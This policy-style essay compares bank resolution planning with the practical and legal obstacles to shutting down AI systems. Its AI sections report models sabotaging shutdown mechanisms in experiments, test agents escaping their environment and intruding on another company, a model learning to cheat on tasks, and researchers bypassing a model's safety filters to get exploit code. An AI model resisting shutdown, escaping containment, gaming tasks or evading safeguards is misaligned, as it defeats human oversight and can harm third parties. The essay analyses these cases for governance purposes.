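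A better plan might not have helped much, since few bidders could have examined a $209 billion bank in a day, even if the FDIC had known whom to call. A practical test might have helped more. In 2022 SVB didn't test whether it could borrow from the Federal Reserve's discount window, and when the run came it lacked suitable collateral and the arrangements to pledge it.

Signature Bank in New York, which failed two days after SVB, had never filed a plan, as its first was due in June 2023. The FDIC nevertheless treated the two banks alike, setting up a bridge bank for each and protecting every depositor, and it sold most of Signature within eight days, faster than SVB. This doesn't prove that SVB's plan was useless, because Signature was only about half the size and FDIC staff had discussed its possible failure in an exercise in November 2022. But it is hard to find any sign that the plan made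 a difference. The staff in that exercise didn't predict events very well, concluding that Signature would probably go into liquidation.

### The British subsidiary

Silicon Valley Bank UK had about £11.6 billion of assets and no critical functions, so the Bank of England's preferred strategy was the insolvency procedure for small banks. On Friday 10 March customers withdrew about 30 percent of its deposits in five or six hours. The Bank of England announced that the subsidiary would enter insolvency unless important new information emerged.

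The announcement attracted buyers. Officials also wanted customers to keep access to their accounts, because the bank lent to and took deposits from a concentrated group of British technology companies. They prepared for an insolvency and a sale at the same time. When the bank failed to sell itself, the Bank of England used its resolution powers to transfer the shares to HSBC for £1 and wrote down the capital instruments that the American parent held.

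All this took less than 72 hours, with little advance planning for this particular bank. The Bank of England relied on general preparations instead. It had standard documents for every available strategy, so staff who didn't know the bank could start work quickly.

A change to the bank's legal structure also helped. The British business had been a branch of the American bank until 2022, when it became a subsidiary, partly because of Prudential Regulation Authority policy and partly because the business planned to grow. A branch has no shares of its own to sell, so a transfer over the weekend would probably have been much harder if it had still been one. The subsidiary still depended on its parent for technology, and the Bank of England had to coordinate with the FDIC to keep it operating. Even so, this is the clearest example among the four cases of a structural change that gave the authorities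 another option.

### First Republic

First Republic, a San Francisco bank for wealthy customers, filed its plan on 1 December 2022, the same day as SVB. It had filed two earlier plans, but FDIC (2023), a staff memo on the filing rule, notes that the last was from 2018, when the bank was much smaller.

In the public part of its *CIDI Resolution Plan* (2022), First Republic called its own failure "highly unlikely" and its deposits relatively stable. It believed that the FDIC could resolve it without extraordinary government support. Most of the figures were from the end of 2021, before interest rates rose. The bonds First Republic intended to hold to maturity were then worth $23.4 billion, more than the $22.3 billion at which it carried them in its accounts. The plan therefore showed a gain on bonds that were about to lose value as rates rose.

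First Republic's customers began to withdraw large sums on 10 March, the day SVB failed. The bank survived until 1 May, partly by borrowing from the Federal Reserve, including from a new emergency programme. The FDIC then sold it to JPMorgan Chase for $10.6 billion. As part of the sale, the FDIC agreed to share losses on some loans for five years and gave JPMorgan Chase a five-year loan. The branches reopened that morning, and no depositor lost money.

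First Republic was partly right about government support. The government didn't invoke the systemic risk exception, but the insurance fund lost an estimated $13 billion. The bank had also accurately described itself as having one material entity, no holding company and no foreign offices. This simple structure probably made it easier to sell in one piece, but it came mainly from the way First Republic had always done business, not from the planning rule.

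### Whether Credit Suisse's plan was executable

Credit Suisse had been in trouble for years. In the first half of October 2022, clients withdrew up to 15 billion Swiss francs (CHF) a day. The bank had started with about CHF 230 billion of cash and easily sold assets, and it survived without central bank help. In March 2023, the American bank failures, a delay to the bank's annual report and a large shareholder's public remarks set off another run. By Sunday 19 March, Credit Suisse's capital still met the legal requirements, but FINMA, the Swiss financial supervisor and resolution authority, judged that the bank had reached the point of non-viability because it was running out of cash.

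FINMA had been preparing for this since the summer of 2022. It would have cancelled Credit Suisse's shares and lowest-ranking bonds, converted its bail-in bonds into new shares and appointed new managers. The Swiss National Bank would have lent up to CHF 100 billion with a government guarantee. On Monday the bank would have reopened with core capital of about 44 percent of its risk-weighted assets, roughly three times what Tarn, the imaginary British group, had after its bail-in. FINMA thought a smaller conversion might have been enough to reopen the bank, but that a long restructuring could have used up the new capital and left bankruptcy as the only fallback.

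The Financial Stability Board concluded that FINMA could have carried out this plan. FINMA had valued the bank for a bail-in twice, in November 2022 and March 2023. It knew of no ordinary savers holding the bail-in bonds, and it sent near-final legal documents to foreign authorities on the Saturday morning. The main foreign authorities said they were ready to support the resolution. FINMA had at first needed seven to ten days to prepare, and by the end it needed five.

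American securities law gives some reason to doubt that Credit Suisse's resolution plan would have worked. Converting bonds held by American investors into shares counts as a sale of securities, so the bank would have had to register the new shares or qualify for an exemption. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the law, doesn't confirm exemptions in advance, so the bank would have had to rely on its lawyers' opinion. SEC staff also thought it would be difficult to prepare the required disclosures over a weekend. Hill warns that legal uncertainty of this kind could call an entire single-point-of-entry resolution into question. FINMA expected its approach to comply with the law, but no court or regulator had approved it.

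The government-backed loan had no basis in existing law. Ministers could introduce it by emergency decree only because officials had already drafted a law for the purpose. Credit Suisse's own preparations also had problems. Three months before the bank failed, the Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Agencies Announce Results of Resolution Plan Review* (2022) identified two deficiencies in its latest US plan, one in governance and one in cash-flow forecasting. The plan covered a bankruptcy of the American business, so the deficiencies don't mean that the Swiss bail-in would have failed. But forecasting cash is important at a bank that is failing because of withdrawals.

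The Financial Stability Board was also assessing a standard it had written, and consulted the authorities whose decisions it was reviewing. Even so, the valuations and draft documents are solid evidence that FINMA could have put Credit Suisse into resolution that weekend. It is much less certain that clients would have stopped withdrawing their money on Monday.

### Why the Swiss authorities chose a merger

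The authorities could arrange a merger, put the bank into resolution or nationalise it. They rejected nationalisation early because they thought it would be worse for taxpayers and less likely to stabilise the bank. On 19 March, UBS agreed to buy Credit Suisse. An emergency decree had removed the shareholders' right to vote on the deal, so UBS could commit itself that day. The merger took almost three months to complete.

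The Swiss National Bank provided two new credit lines of up to CHF 100 billion each, one of them with a government guarantee. The government also promised to cover up to CHF 9 billion of losses on certain assets, after UBS had borne the first CHF 5 billion. Credit Suisse's shareholders received UBS shares worth CHF 3 billion, while holders of its Additional Tier 1 bonds lost about CHF 16 billion. This reversed the usual order of losses. FINMA had been ready to convert the bail-in bonds, but their holders were spared.

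In August 2023 UBS gave up the guarantee and announced that Credit Suisse had repaid the central bank's loans. Taxpayers therefore appear to have lost nothing on these measures, though they risked a loss for several months.

Officials chose the merger mainly because markets were already nervous about American banks, and they feared that a bail-in imposing losses on more than CHF 50 billion of capital and bonds might frighten investors in other banks. Officials also doubted that clients would trust Credit Suisse as an independent bank, even with plenty of capital. The bank hadn't run short of capital, and a bail-in brings in no cash. UBS could offer clients a strong owner as soon as the deal was announced.

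Gould quotes Karin Keller-Sutter, the finance minister at the time, as saying that following the plan was legally possible but that "the economic damage would be considerable".

Many others were less worried. In July 2023 an official who led the Financial Stability Board's work on the review interviewed 13 large investors. They said most of the market had expected a resolution, and they regarded Credit Suisse's problems as specific to that bank. Most of the foreign authorities and private institutions that a Swiss expert group interviewed also thought the danger of a financial crisis was considerably less serious than the Swiss National Bank and the finance ministry did. Neither view can be tested, but these people spoke after markets had calmed down and wouldn't have been responsible if a bail-in had gone wrong.

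The authorities are easier to criticise for having prepared only one kind of resolution. They hadn't planned to sell Credit Suisse to another bank through a resolution, because they thought it too large and complex. With such a plan, they might have combined the sale to UBS with losses for shareholders and bondholders in the normal order. They would still have needed the emergency decree to override UBS's shareholders, and probably the public loans. But Global Relay's *How recent bank failures provide lessons for crisis management* reports that Agustín Carstens, who headed the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, thought even the existing plan would have required less public support, because more of Credit Suisse's creditors would have borne losses.

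FINMA's preparations were still useful, since it would have imposed the bail-in if the talks with UBS had failed. But the merger had a lasting downside, because it left Switzerland with one very large bank instead of two. That is why the country is now debating how much capital UBS should hold against its foreign subsidiaries.

### The Inspector General's review of the FDIC

The Inspector General's staff reviewed the FDIC's procedures and planning documents, interviewed officials, and compared the results with the FDIC's own guidance on preparing for a crisis. They concluded that the FDIC's readiness to resolve large regional banks was "not sufficiently mature". One reason was that the FDIC had expected to have much more time.

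| Stage | Length in the FDIC's model timeline | SVB | Signature | First Republic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On watch | 270 days | 323 days | 345 days | None |
| Heightened monitoring | 180 days | None | None | 48 days |
| Final preparations | 90 days | 1 day | 2 days | 4 days |

The FDIC had some warning that its timeline was too slow. In November 2022 one of its senior officials told an advisory committee that if a large regional bank failed, it would probably be because it ran out of cash, and it would fail quickly. The general guidance still left important decisions, such as who would do what, to the heightened monitoring stage, which never came for SVB and Signature.

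Two FDIC divisions had to work together. One had been responsible since 2019 for planning the resolution of the largest banks, and the other had long experience of closing smaller ones. The planners gave their colleagues access to SVB's plan on 9 March, the day before the bank failed. These colleagues generally didn't know the new procedures for large banks, so they followed those for smaller ones. The divisions sometimes duplicated work, and their repeated requests for data confused the failed banks' employees.

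The branch that prepared for large failures was also understaffed, with 28 of its 97 posts vacant at the end of February 2023. Officials had identified 15 significant gaps in the technology they would need. For example, they had no way to secure a large failed bank's computer systems. When the banks failed, the FDIC filled some of the gaps by using the banks' own systems and staff.

The FDIC had also delayed the banks' plans by suspending filing in November 2018 while it reconsidered the rule. It lifted the suspension for the largest banks only in January 2021. Without the suspension, SVB and First Republic would probably have filed in 2019 and Signature in 2021, and the FDIC would have had time to ask for improvements. Officials considered First Republic's plan more mature than SVB's because it had been through earlier rounds of review. This is modest evidence that such reviews improve plans.

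Some preparations worked well. The FDIC had templates for setting up a bridge bank and a standing arrangement for finding executives, so it could quickly open two bridge banks and appoint their chief executives. It also offered retention packages to thousands of employees whom the bridge banks needed.

The review is good evidence of what the FDIC lacked. But it can't establish how much cost or disruption better planning would have avoided, because the Inspector General had no similar bank failure with better planning for comparison. The review also left the FDIC's valuation and sale of the banks to later reviews. The FDIC accepted all 11 recommendations and planned to carry them out by the end of June 2026.

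Better plans from the banks wouldn't have solved some of the FDIC's most expensive problems. Hill explains that the FDIC borrowed from the Federal Reserve at a penalty rate to finance the failed banks and took nearly nine months to repay the loans in full. Its computer model for comparing bids often needed days of work, and the FDIC has since replaced it with one that takes hours. Hill also considers bridge banks a costly last resort, but the FDIC's 2024 rule had a strong bias towards plans built around one until the FDIC waived that requirement in 2025. If Hill is right, banks were preparing in detail for an outcome the FDIC should have been trying to avoid.

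### The rising cost of American bank failures

Michael Ohlrogge, a law professor at New York University, estimates in *Why Have Uninsured Depositors Become De Facto Insured?* (2025) that a change in how the FDIC resolves banks has cost the agency at least $45 billion over fifteen years. He found that uninsured depositors normally lost money in bank failures before 2008, but have lost money in only about 6 percent of failures since then. Institutional Investor's *The Extra $45 Billion Cost to Bail Out VC Firms* reports that the 539 failures since 2008 cost the FDIC $131 billion and uninsured depositors only $190 million.

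Ohlrogge's explanation is that the FDIC began to sell almost every failed bank as a whole, including its uninsured deposits. About $41 billion of the extra cost comes from new inefficiencies in the resolution process, and the other $4 billion or so has a different cause.

Gould cites these figures and worries that resolution planning may have contributed to the FDIC's decline. Planning is unlikely to be an important cause, because uninsured depositors stopped taking losses in 2008 and the FDIC didn't require banks to file plans until 2012. Even then, the rule covered only banks with at least $50 billion of assets. Of the 539 banks that failed, SVB and First Republic appear to be the only ones that had filed a plan. Planning could still have done harm indirectly, by taking staff and attention away from the FDIC's sales process, but Ohlrogge's estimate doesn't isolate that effect.

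The estimate also can't be used to defend planning, because an increase in costs over a period that began with a financial crisis is weak evidence of what those costs would have been with better or worse plans. The estimate does suggest that the FDIC could save a lot of money by selling banks differently, which fits Hill's emphasis on attracting more bidders and giving them better data.

### The dispute over practical value

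Gould's main objection is that the plans are of little use in a crisis. He says teams at the banks and agencies spend months or years producing and checking them, and that they contain long narratives and endless appendices. In his view they come from a compliance exercise, and managers or officials dealing with a failing bank couldn't easily consult them. He points out that neither SVB nor Credit Suisse followed its plan.

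The events of 2023 support his view of the documents. SVB's plan seems to have made no difference, and First Republic's was already out of date in important respects when the bank filed it. But preparation can still help when the authorities depart from a plan. The Bank of England was able to abandon its preferred strategy for Silicon Valley Bank UK because it had prepared for the alternatives and the British business was a separate company. FINMA's preparations gave the Swiss authorities a fallback in their talks with UBS. The most useful preparations were things that officials could use immediately, such as templates, valuations and a company whose shares they could sell.

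The Bank of England is much more positive about planning. It concedes on the web page for its *Resolvability Assessment Framework* (2019) that resolving a large bank will never be easy, but considers resolution better than a bailout. It cites the sale of Silicon Valley Bank UK as evidence that it is ready to use its powers. Its Financial Policy Committee goes further and, as Smith notes, treats credible resolution arrangements as one reason for a lower benchmark for banks' capital. The committee reasons that banks need less capital because crises will be rarer if investors who expect to bear losses restrain risk-taking, and because an orderly failure does less damage.

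Silicon Valley Bank UK provides little support for the lower benchmark. It was small, it had no critical functions and a healthy bank bought it. The benchmark matters most for the largest banks, which may have no buyer, leaving the Bank of England to rely on a bail-in. The nearest precedent is Credit Suisse, where the authorities had a bail-in ready and decided against it. British officials might be more willing to use one, but the case for less capital depends on that willingness holding in a nervous market, as well as on their ability to carry out a bail-in.

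Evidence from funding costs is more favourable to the Bank of England. The Bank estimates that the hidden subsidy to large British banks shrank sharply between 2010 and 2016, mainly because of the resolution regime. But planning, the bail-in power and the requirement for banks to issue certain debt all arrived in that period, so comparing the two dates can't separate their effects. The comparison also stops in 2016. Holders of Credit Suisse's bail-in bonds escaped without a loss in 2023, which may have made lenders more hopeful of a rescue.

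## What stands in the way of shutting down an AI system today

When the Bank of England sold Silicon Valley Bank UK, it knew which company it was selling, who owned the shares and which law allowed the transfer. An official who wanted to shut down an AI system would first have to decide whether to end a training run, withdraw a model from customers, halt agents already at work, or close a whole company. Different people control each of these steps, and each step does a different kind of damage.

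### Four kinds of shutdown

A training run is the long computation in which a developer creates or improves a model. The developer can stop it at any time, and customers would hardly notice because they don't yet depend on the model. But the developer loses time and money, and may fall behind its competitors. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how the law halts dangerous systems, gives two examples from this year. In February Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, moved one model's training back to an earlier stage after finding that the model had learned to cheat on its tasks. In August OpenAI paused some internal work on a model called Astra because it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached OpenAI's highest danger level for cyberattacks. Development of Astra continued. In both cases the developer decided for itself what to stop, and Anthropic didn't disclose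 its decision for six months.

People and businesses use a commercial AI model by sending it requests over the internet. The developer can stop the model from answering, and a cloud company that sells access to it can close its service. Every product built on the model then fails or has to switch to another model. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone with a copy of them can keep running it.

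An agent is a model connected to a program that lets it act, for example by sending emails, running code or paying bills. Often one company makes the model, another runs the program and a third owns the system the agent changes, so no one company can stop everything alone.

A company's owners can close it, and a court can wind it up if it goes bankrupt. All its customers could then lose service at once, and its suppliers and investors would lose money. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Closing the company might not stop its models, because the weights are valuable and a buyer could keep running them.

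Rosenbacke and colleagues also want each developer to name the person inside the company who can stop a system, rather than only recommend stopping it, and to show that someone has used or tested that power. Bank regulators have reached a similar view of untested manuals. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that at most developers, outsiders can ask, warn or publish, but can't stop anything.

### Stopping an agent at work

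Perez lists six places where someone could interrupt an agent.

| Where | Who usually controls it | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Its developer | Instructions the model has already given |
| Connections to tools and other services | The business using the agent | The program, which may try another route |
| The server running the agent's program | That business or its cloud supplier | The program, if someone restarts it elsewhere |
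| The servers running the model | The developer | The program, with requests already sent |
| The processors | A chip maker or regulator | Chips already in use, because export controls restrict only buying them |
| The electricity | A utility or data centre | Effects on other systems |

Suppose Calder, the imaginary British bank, uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent has approved 100 invoices, and the program has sent 40 of the payments and has 60 waiting. If the developer switches off the model, the program may still send those 60. Switching off the model would also disable every other service at Calder that uses it, perhaps including the fraud checks. Calder could do better by cancelling the program's access to the bank's accounts, which would stop the 60 payments and leave the fraud checks running. Somebody would still have to check the 40 payments already sent.

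Calder at least knows the agent is its own. In 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into another company's systems. That company stopped the intrusion without knowing whose agents they were.

An agent may also resist being shut down. Perez describes experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 percent of runs so they could finish a task, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. Another group used more realistic and harmless situations and found a rate of about 16 percent. These experiments show that models can behave this way, but not how often they do in ordinary use.

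Resistance is also less of an obstacle than the 97 percent figure suggests, as long as someone outside the agent controls what it can reach. A model's output has no effect until a program carries it out, so cancelling the program's passwords cuts off the agent's access whatever the model writes. A shutdown procedure also has to check who is giving the order. One agent shut itself down and deleted its files because a stranger had changed their display name to match the owner's.

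### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had filters that blocked dangerous requests, especially those about cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that defend computer systems.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers then found a way past Fable's filters. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report and feared that hostile users could do the same. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that the administration asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted.

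At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model, inside or outside the United States. News Times (2026) reported that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company didn't comply. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. It withdrew both models from everyone that day and left its other models running.

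Anthropic complied with the directive but disagreed with it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it called the bypass narrow and complained that the government had offered only verbal evidence. It later reported that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre considered Fable's safeguards extremely strong.

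The government explained itself mostly in general terms. Lutnick wrote on 26 June that work with Anthropic on the risks had brought "significant progress", according to Fortune (2026). After the order ended, he wrote on X that the two weeks had been spent making sure Fable was in "alignment" with US interests. Perez notes that the government disclosed no specific national security finding, so outsiders can't judge whether the danger justified the order.

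On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Meanwhile Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, though it also blocked harmless requests more often. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and the next day Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on its own services. The company said it would restore Fable 5 on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms as quickly as possible, and it was still discussing access to Mythos for its other partners.

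### What Anthropic could and couldn't separate

Anthropic could easily switch the models off, but separability was a problem. The government's order was aimed at foreigners, and the company's systems couldn't separate users by nationality, so Americans were cut off as well.

The company could restrict access in other ways. It could withdraw two models and keep the rest, and it knew which organisations used Mythos. The partial return on 26 June restored access by organisation. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the exemption covered trusted organisations and their foreign employees, so nobody had to check each person's nationality. If the government had taken this approach from the start, some of the defenders using Mythos might never have lost access.

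The case is weaker evidence about the harm a shutdown would do. Fable had been public for only three days, so few businesses could have relied on it, and those that did could switch to an older Claude model. Withdrawing a model that hospitals or banks had used for a year would be a much harder test. Anthropic also cooperated within hours, so the episode doesn't show what would happen if a developer refused, or if copies of the model were running elsewhere.

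### An export rule used as a stop button

Lutnick relied on two export control provisions. One allows temporary controls on new technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets the Commerce Department require a licence if an export might help the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia, but the order covered foreigners from every country.

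It's also doubtful that using a model over the internet is an export. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software generally wasn't, and Congress was considering a bill to extend the law to cover it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's best argument, that a foreign developer could send a model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers. The essay replies that American export rules don't treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though an expert could laboriously work out the source code from it. This seems a good reason to doubt the order's legality, though it doesn't address whether the danger was real.

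On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives asked Lutnick what evidence was behind the order, what the criteria were for restoring access and who would make that decision. They also asked whether other companies' models had the same capability (Members of Congress, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Five days later a customer with employees in Canada sued to cancel the order.

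A British bank facing a direction from the Bank of England would know most of this from the start, and could object and appeal. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted the law to set out a process for it. The government's best defence is that Congress hadn't created such a process, so officials who believed the threat was urgent used the powers they had.

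### How often anyone stops a harmful system

One prominent case can't show whether authorities and companies usually manage to stop harmful AI, so Perez looked for a pattern in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classified 1,400 incidents using the same instructions. Perez settled their disagreements by rules set in advance and excluded 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental to the harm.

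In 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents, or about 80 percent, nothing stopped the system while it was doing harm. Companies chose to stop the system in 76 of the other 241, government agencies stopped it in 58, courts in 41, and platforms or cloud providers in 34. An automatic cutoff inside the system stopped it in only 32.

The models also classified whether a stop had been possible in each of the 972 incidents without one. In 340, someone could have stopped the system but didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but something was missing, usually a person or body with the authority to use existing technology. For example, American courts used a program called COMPAS to predict whether defendants would reoffend, and nobody halted it even after critics had documented its errors and racial bias. In other cases the technology was missing. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot failed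 to recognise a white lorry against a bright sky, and the driver died.

| What was missing | Authority | Technology |
|---|---|---|
| All 632 incidents | 506 | 126 |
| False or harmful information | 236 | 50 |
| Harm to society | 129 | 14 |
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 |
| Systems acting with little supervision, whatever the harm | 5 | 30 |

The 80 percent figure depends partly on how Perez defined a stop and where the data came from. When a security robot hit a small child in a shopping mall, the mall took its robots out of service within days, but under Perez's definition the incident had no stop because the harm was already over. A system that someone stops before it does any damage may never reach the database. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how often people stop dangerous AI in general.

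The division between authority and technology is less reliable. The two models agreed on what had stopped a system in about 80 percent of incidents, but agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60 percent. Perez has no measure of agreement on the type of gap. One rule classified fake images and similar content spread through online platforms as a lack of authority. Someone who thought the main problem was detecting such content would classify many of the 506 cases as a lack of technology instead. Perez also rechecked 24 difficult incidents on which the models had agreed, and changed the classification of five.

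The last row of the table matters most to anyone worried about agents, but it covers only 35 incidents. Technology was missing in 30 of them, of which 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and only six involved software agents. Only two of the study's 1,213 incidents involved a system resisting interruption, and the data end in May 2026, before the withdrawal of Fable 5. The study is good evidence that institutions do most of the stopping, but it can't yet show whether anyone could stop a software agent.

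### What existing law requires

Perez also examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. The 40 include 13 similar American state laws on companion chatbots, and counting those as one would make it seven out of 28. Some of the seven have little to do with dangerous systems. For example, a California law requires a developer to cancel a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has removed the system's ability to label its output as AI-generated.

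Only three of the seven deal with stopping a running system. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people, unless the company has good cause to refuse. In Vietnam, developers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and officials can also order a suspension.

The third is the EU's AI Act. Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff or banks use to judge borrowers. The company supplying the system must build it so that a human overseer can bring it to a halt in a "safe state", using a "stop" button or something similar. The Act doesn't define a safe state. For the supplier-payment agent at Calder, it might mean that no payment was half finished and that staff had a list of those already sent. The Act gives no public authority the power to press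 the button, though a business using a system must suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk.

Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The duty therefore probably doesn't bind most suppliers yet.

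General-purpose models such as Fable 5 come under separate rules. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power is much closer to what the US government did in June, and it has a clear legal basis. But it concerns whether the model is on the market, and using it wouldn't by itself stop agents from carrying out instructions they had already received.

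### Two American proposals

SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed on 29 September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of a training run, the model and any modified versions they controlled. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed a similar capability. Developers would also have had to state in advance when they would carry out a full shutdown, and to consider whether it could disrupt critical infrastructure.

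On 23 July 2026, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives. By early October the bill had got no further than a subcommittee. The draft dated 13 July covers AI systems whose training used more than $100 million of computing power, if the company sells access to them and earns at least $500 million a year from them. The company would have to be able to stop the model from answering, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts or kinds of use, and shut the system down. Unlike SB 1047, the draft doesn't mention training runs.

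The secretary of homeland security could order any of these steps after a "covered incident". The term includes an AI system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from monitors, pursuing a goal its developer didn't intend, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage through unintended behaviour. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had obeyed the order, which officials would then verify. Disobeying could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

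This process is much clearer than the one in June. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court. A request to reconsider wouldn't suspend the order, and it would fail if the secretary didn't answer within five days. The bill doesn't give customers who depend on the model a right to ask for reconsideration.

The bill would probably not have authorised the June order, because a user getting past a filter isn't a covered incident and the secretary can act only after an incident has occurred. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, so it may not cover one that begins in a test and spreads to outside systems.

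The draft says less about keeping other services running. When writing the rules, the secretary would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, and whether companies should be able to move operations that depend on a model to a backup system or an earlier version. The secretary could still decide not to require companies to have this ability.

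## Whether structural requirements could make AI shutdown feasible

Most bank requirements exist to keep services running, so that in a resolution customers keep their accounts even though the owners lose their money. Governments can't simply copy these requirements for a safety shutdown of an AI model, which has to end the service but may leave the owners with their company. The requirements fit better when an AI company runs out of money while its model still works properly.

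Lindow, an imaginary American company, sells access to one large model. Its customers include 300 organisations that provide critical services, such as hospitals, payment companies and water utilities. Of these, 210 have tested a substitute and could switch to it within a day. The other 90 would need up to six months.

### When the company runs out of money

An AI developer might go bankrupt after causing a disaster. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds it very plausible that a sudden liability of about $20 billion would bankrupt most of the AI start-ups it examines. The paper values Anthropic at about $60 billion, which is badly out of date, so the largest developers could probably survive a bigger shock now. Debt is another danger. Axios (2025) reported that Nvidia's chips were collateral for billions of dollars of loans, and lenders would lose part of that security if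 demand for the chips fell.

Lawyers have little experience of AI company bankruptcies. The law firm Spencer Fane explains that an ordinary software company leaves behind code, a customer list and contracts, which everyone knows how to sell. An AI company's main assets are its training data, its model weights, and its licences for data, computing and other companies' models. According to Baker Donelson, another law firm, some of these may need someone's consent or a regulator's clearance before they can be transferred.

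Bank practice carries over quite well here. Lindow could put the model's weights, the staff who run it and the contracts with critical customers into one subsidiary that a buyer could take over as a whole. Its cloud suppliers could agree in advance to keep working for that subsidiary as long as it paid them. Lindow could also set money aside, out of its creditors' reach, to run the model while customers moved elsewhere.

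If running the model costs $100,000 a month for each critical customer, serving the 90 slow ones for six months costs $54 million. If none of the 300 had a substitute, serving them all for that long would cost $180 million. A real developer would need more, because some of its costs wouldn't fall as customers left.

Finding a suitable buyer for a failed AI developer's model is a harder problem. Anyone who takes over a failed bank needs a banking licence, but the United States has no such licence for AI developers. A bankruptcy official has to raise money for creditors, which favours selling to the highest bidder, who might be bad at keeping a powerful model secure. A rule about who may hold the weights would therefore have to exist before the bankruptcy.

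### When the model itself has to stop

Suppose Lindow is profitable but discovers that its model has been helping attackers enter customers' networks, and must switch the model off tonight. The 210 customers with substitutes can manage. The other 90 lose the service at once, and the $54 million can't buy them six more months of it. The money could still pay for staff to check what the model had done, secure storage of the weights, and computers to run something else.

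Replacing an AI model is also harder than switching banks. A pound is worth the same in any bank, but two AI models given the same instructions may behave differently, so a hospital has to test a new model before relying on it.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how this kind of dependence can weaken control. An organisation may keep the legal authority and physical means to stop a system, yet find it increasingly hard to do so because it has no workable alternative. Governments had a similar problem with large banks in 2008. Under the Bank of England's legal test, switching off Lindow's model would be feasible but not credible while 90 critical services would stop with it. An official who knows this may wait too long. The best reason to consider structural requirements for AI is that each tested substitute makes it easier to decide on a shutdown.

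The argument hardly applies to training runs, where the obstacles to shutdown are mostly authority and competition. When agents are shut down, a substitute isn't enough, because somebody also has to deal with the work they leave half finished.

### What others have proposed

Nobody appears to have worked out a full living will or resolution regime for AI developers. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, comes closest by adapting bank regulation to the models that developers use internally. Regulators would designate some laboratories as "Systemically Important AI Institutions" if their failure or compromise would have serious consequences for the rest of the AI industry, and these laboratories would face stricter requirements. For each model, regulators would also estimate how much damage it could do if it misbehaved:

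Effective compute at risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach are each scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous or most widely used system in the industry. A model with 100 units of compute, autonomy of 0.5 and reach of 0.8 would score 40. Halving its autonomy would reduce the score to 20. Systems with high scores would face tighter controls, such as isolation from networks, fewer tools and more independent audits.

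The score could help regulators decide which developers to examine first, but it leaves out the harm from stopping the model, which also grows with the model's reach. Mehta also excludes publicly released products, which are the ones outside customers depend on. Another idea that fits bank practice, from the Carnegie Endowment (2025), is to regulate large AI developers as companies instead of regulating each model or use. The contracts, money and staff involved in preparing for a shutdown belong to the company.

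Perez proposes the most detailed duties for stopping AI:

- Everyone who controls a place where an agent can be stopped must keep the ability to stop it there, and use it when ordered.
- Before an agent goes into use, there must be an interruption plan that binds every company whose help a stop would need.
- In an emergency, a public agency could order cloud companies and other infrastructure providers to interrupt a particular activity. The order would give reasons, expire after a short time unless renewed, and state the conditions for restarting.
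- Hospitals, banks and utilities would have to keep a minimum level of service going during an interruption.
- Some actions would become final only after a delay.

The delay would help with Calder's payment agent, which had already sent 40 payments when staff stopped it. If each payment had become final only after an hour, staff could have cancelled any sent within the last hour. The interruption plan is harder to implement, because an agent that can use any service on the internet may involve companies that nobody could have named in advance.

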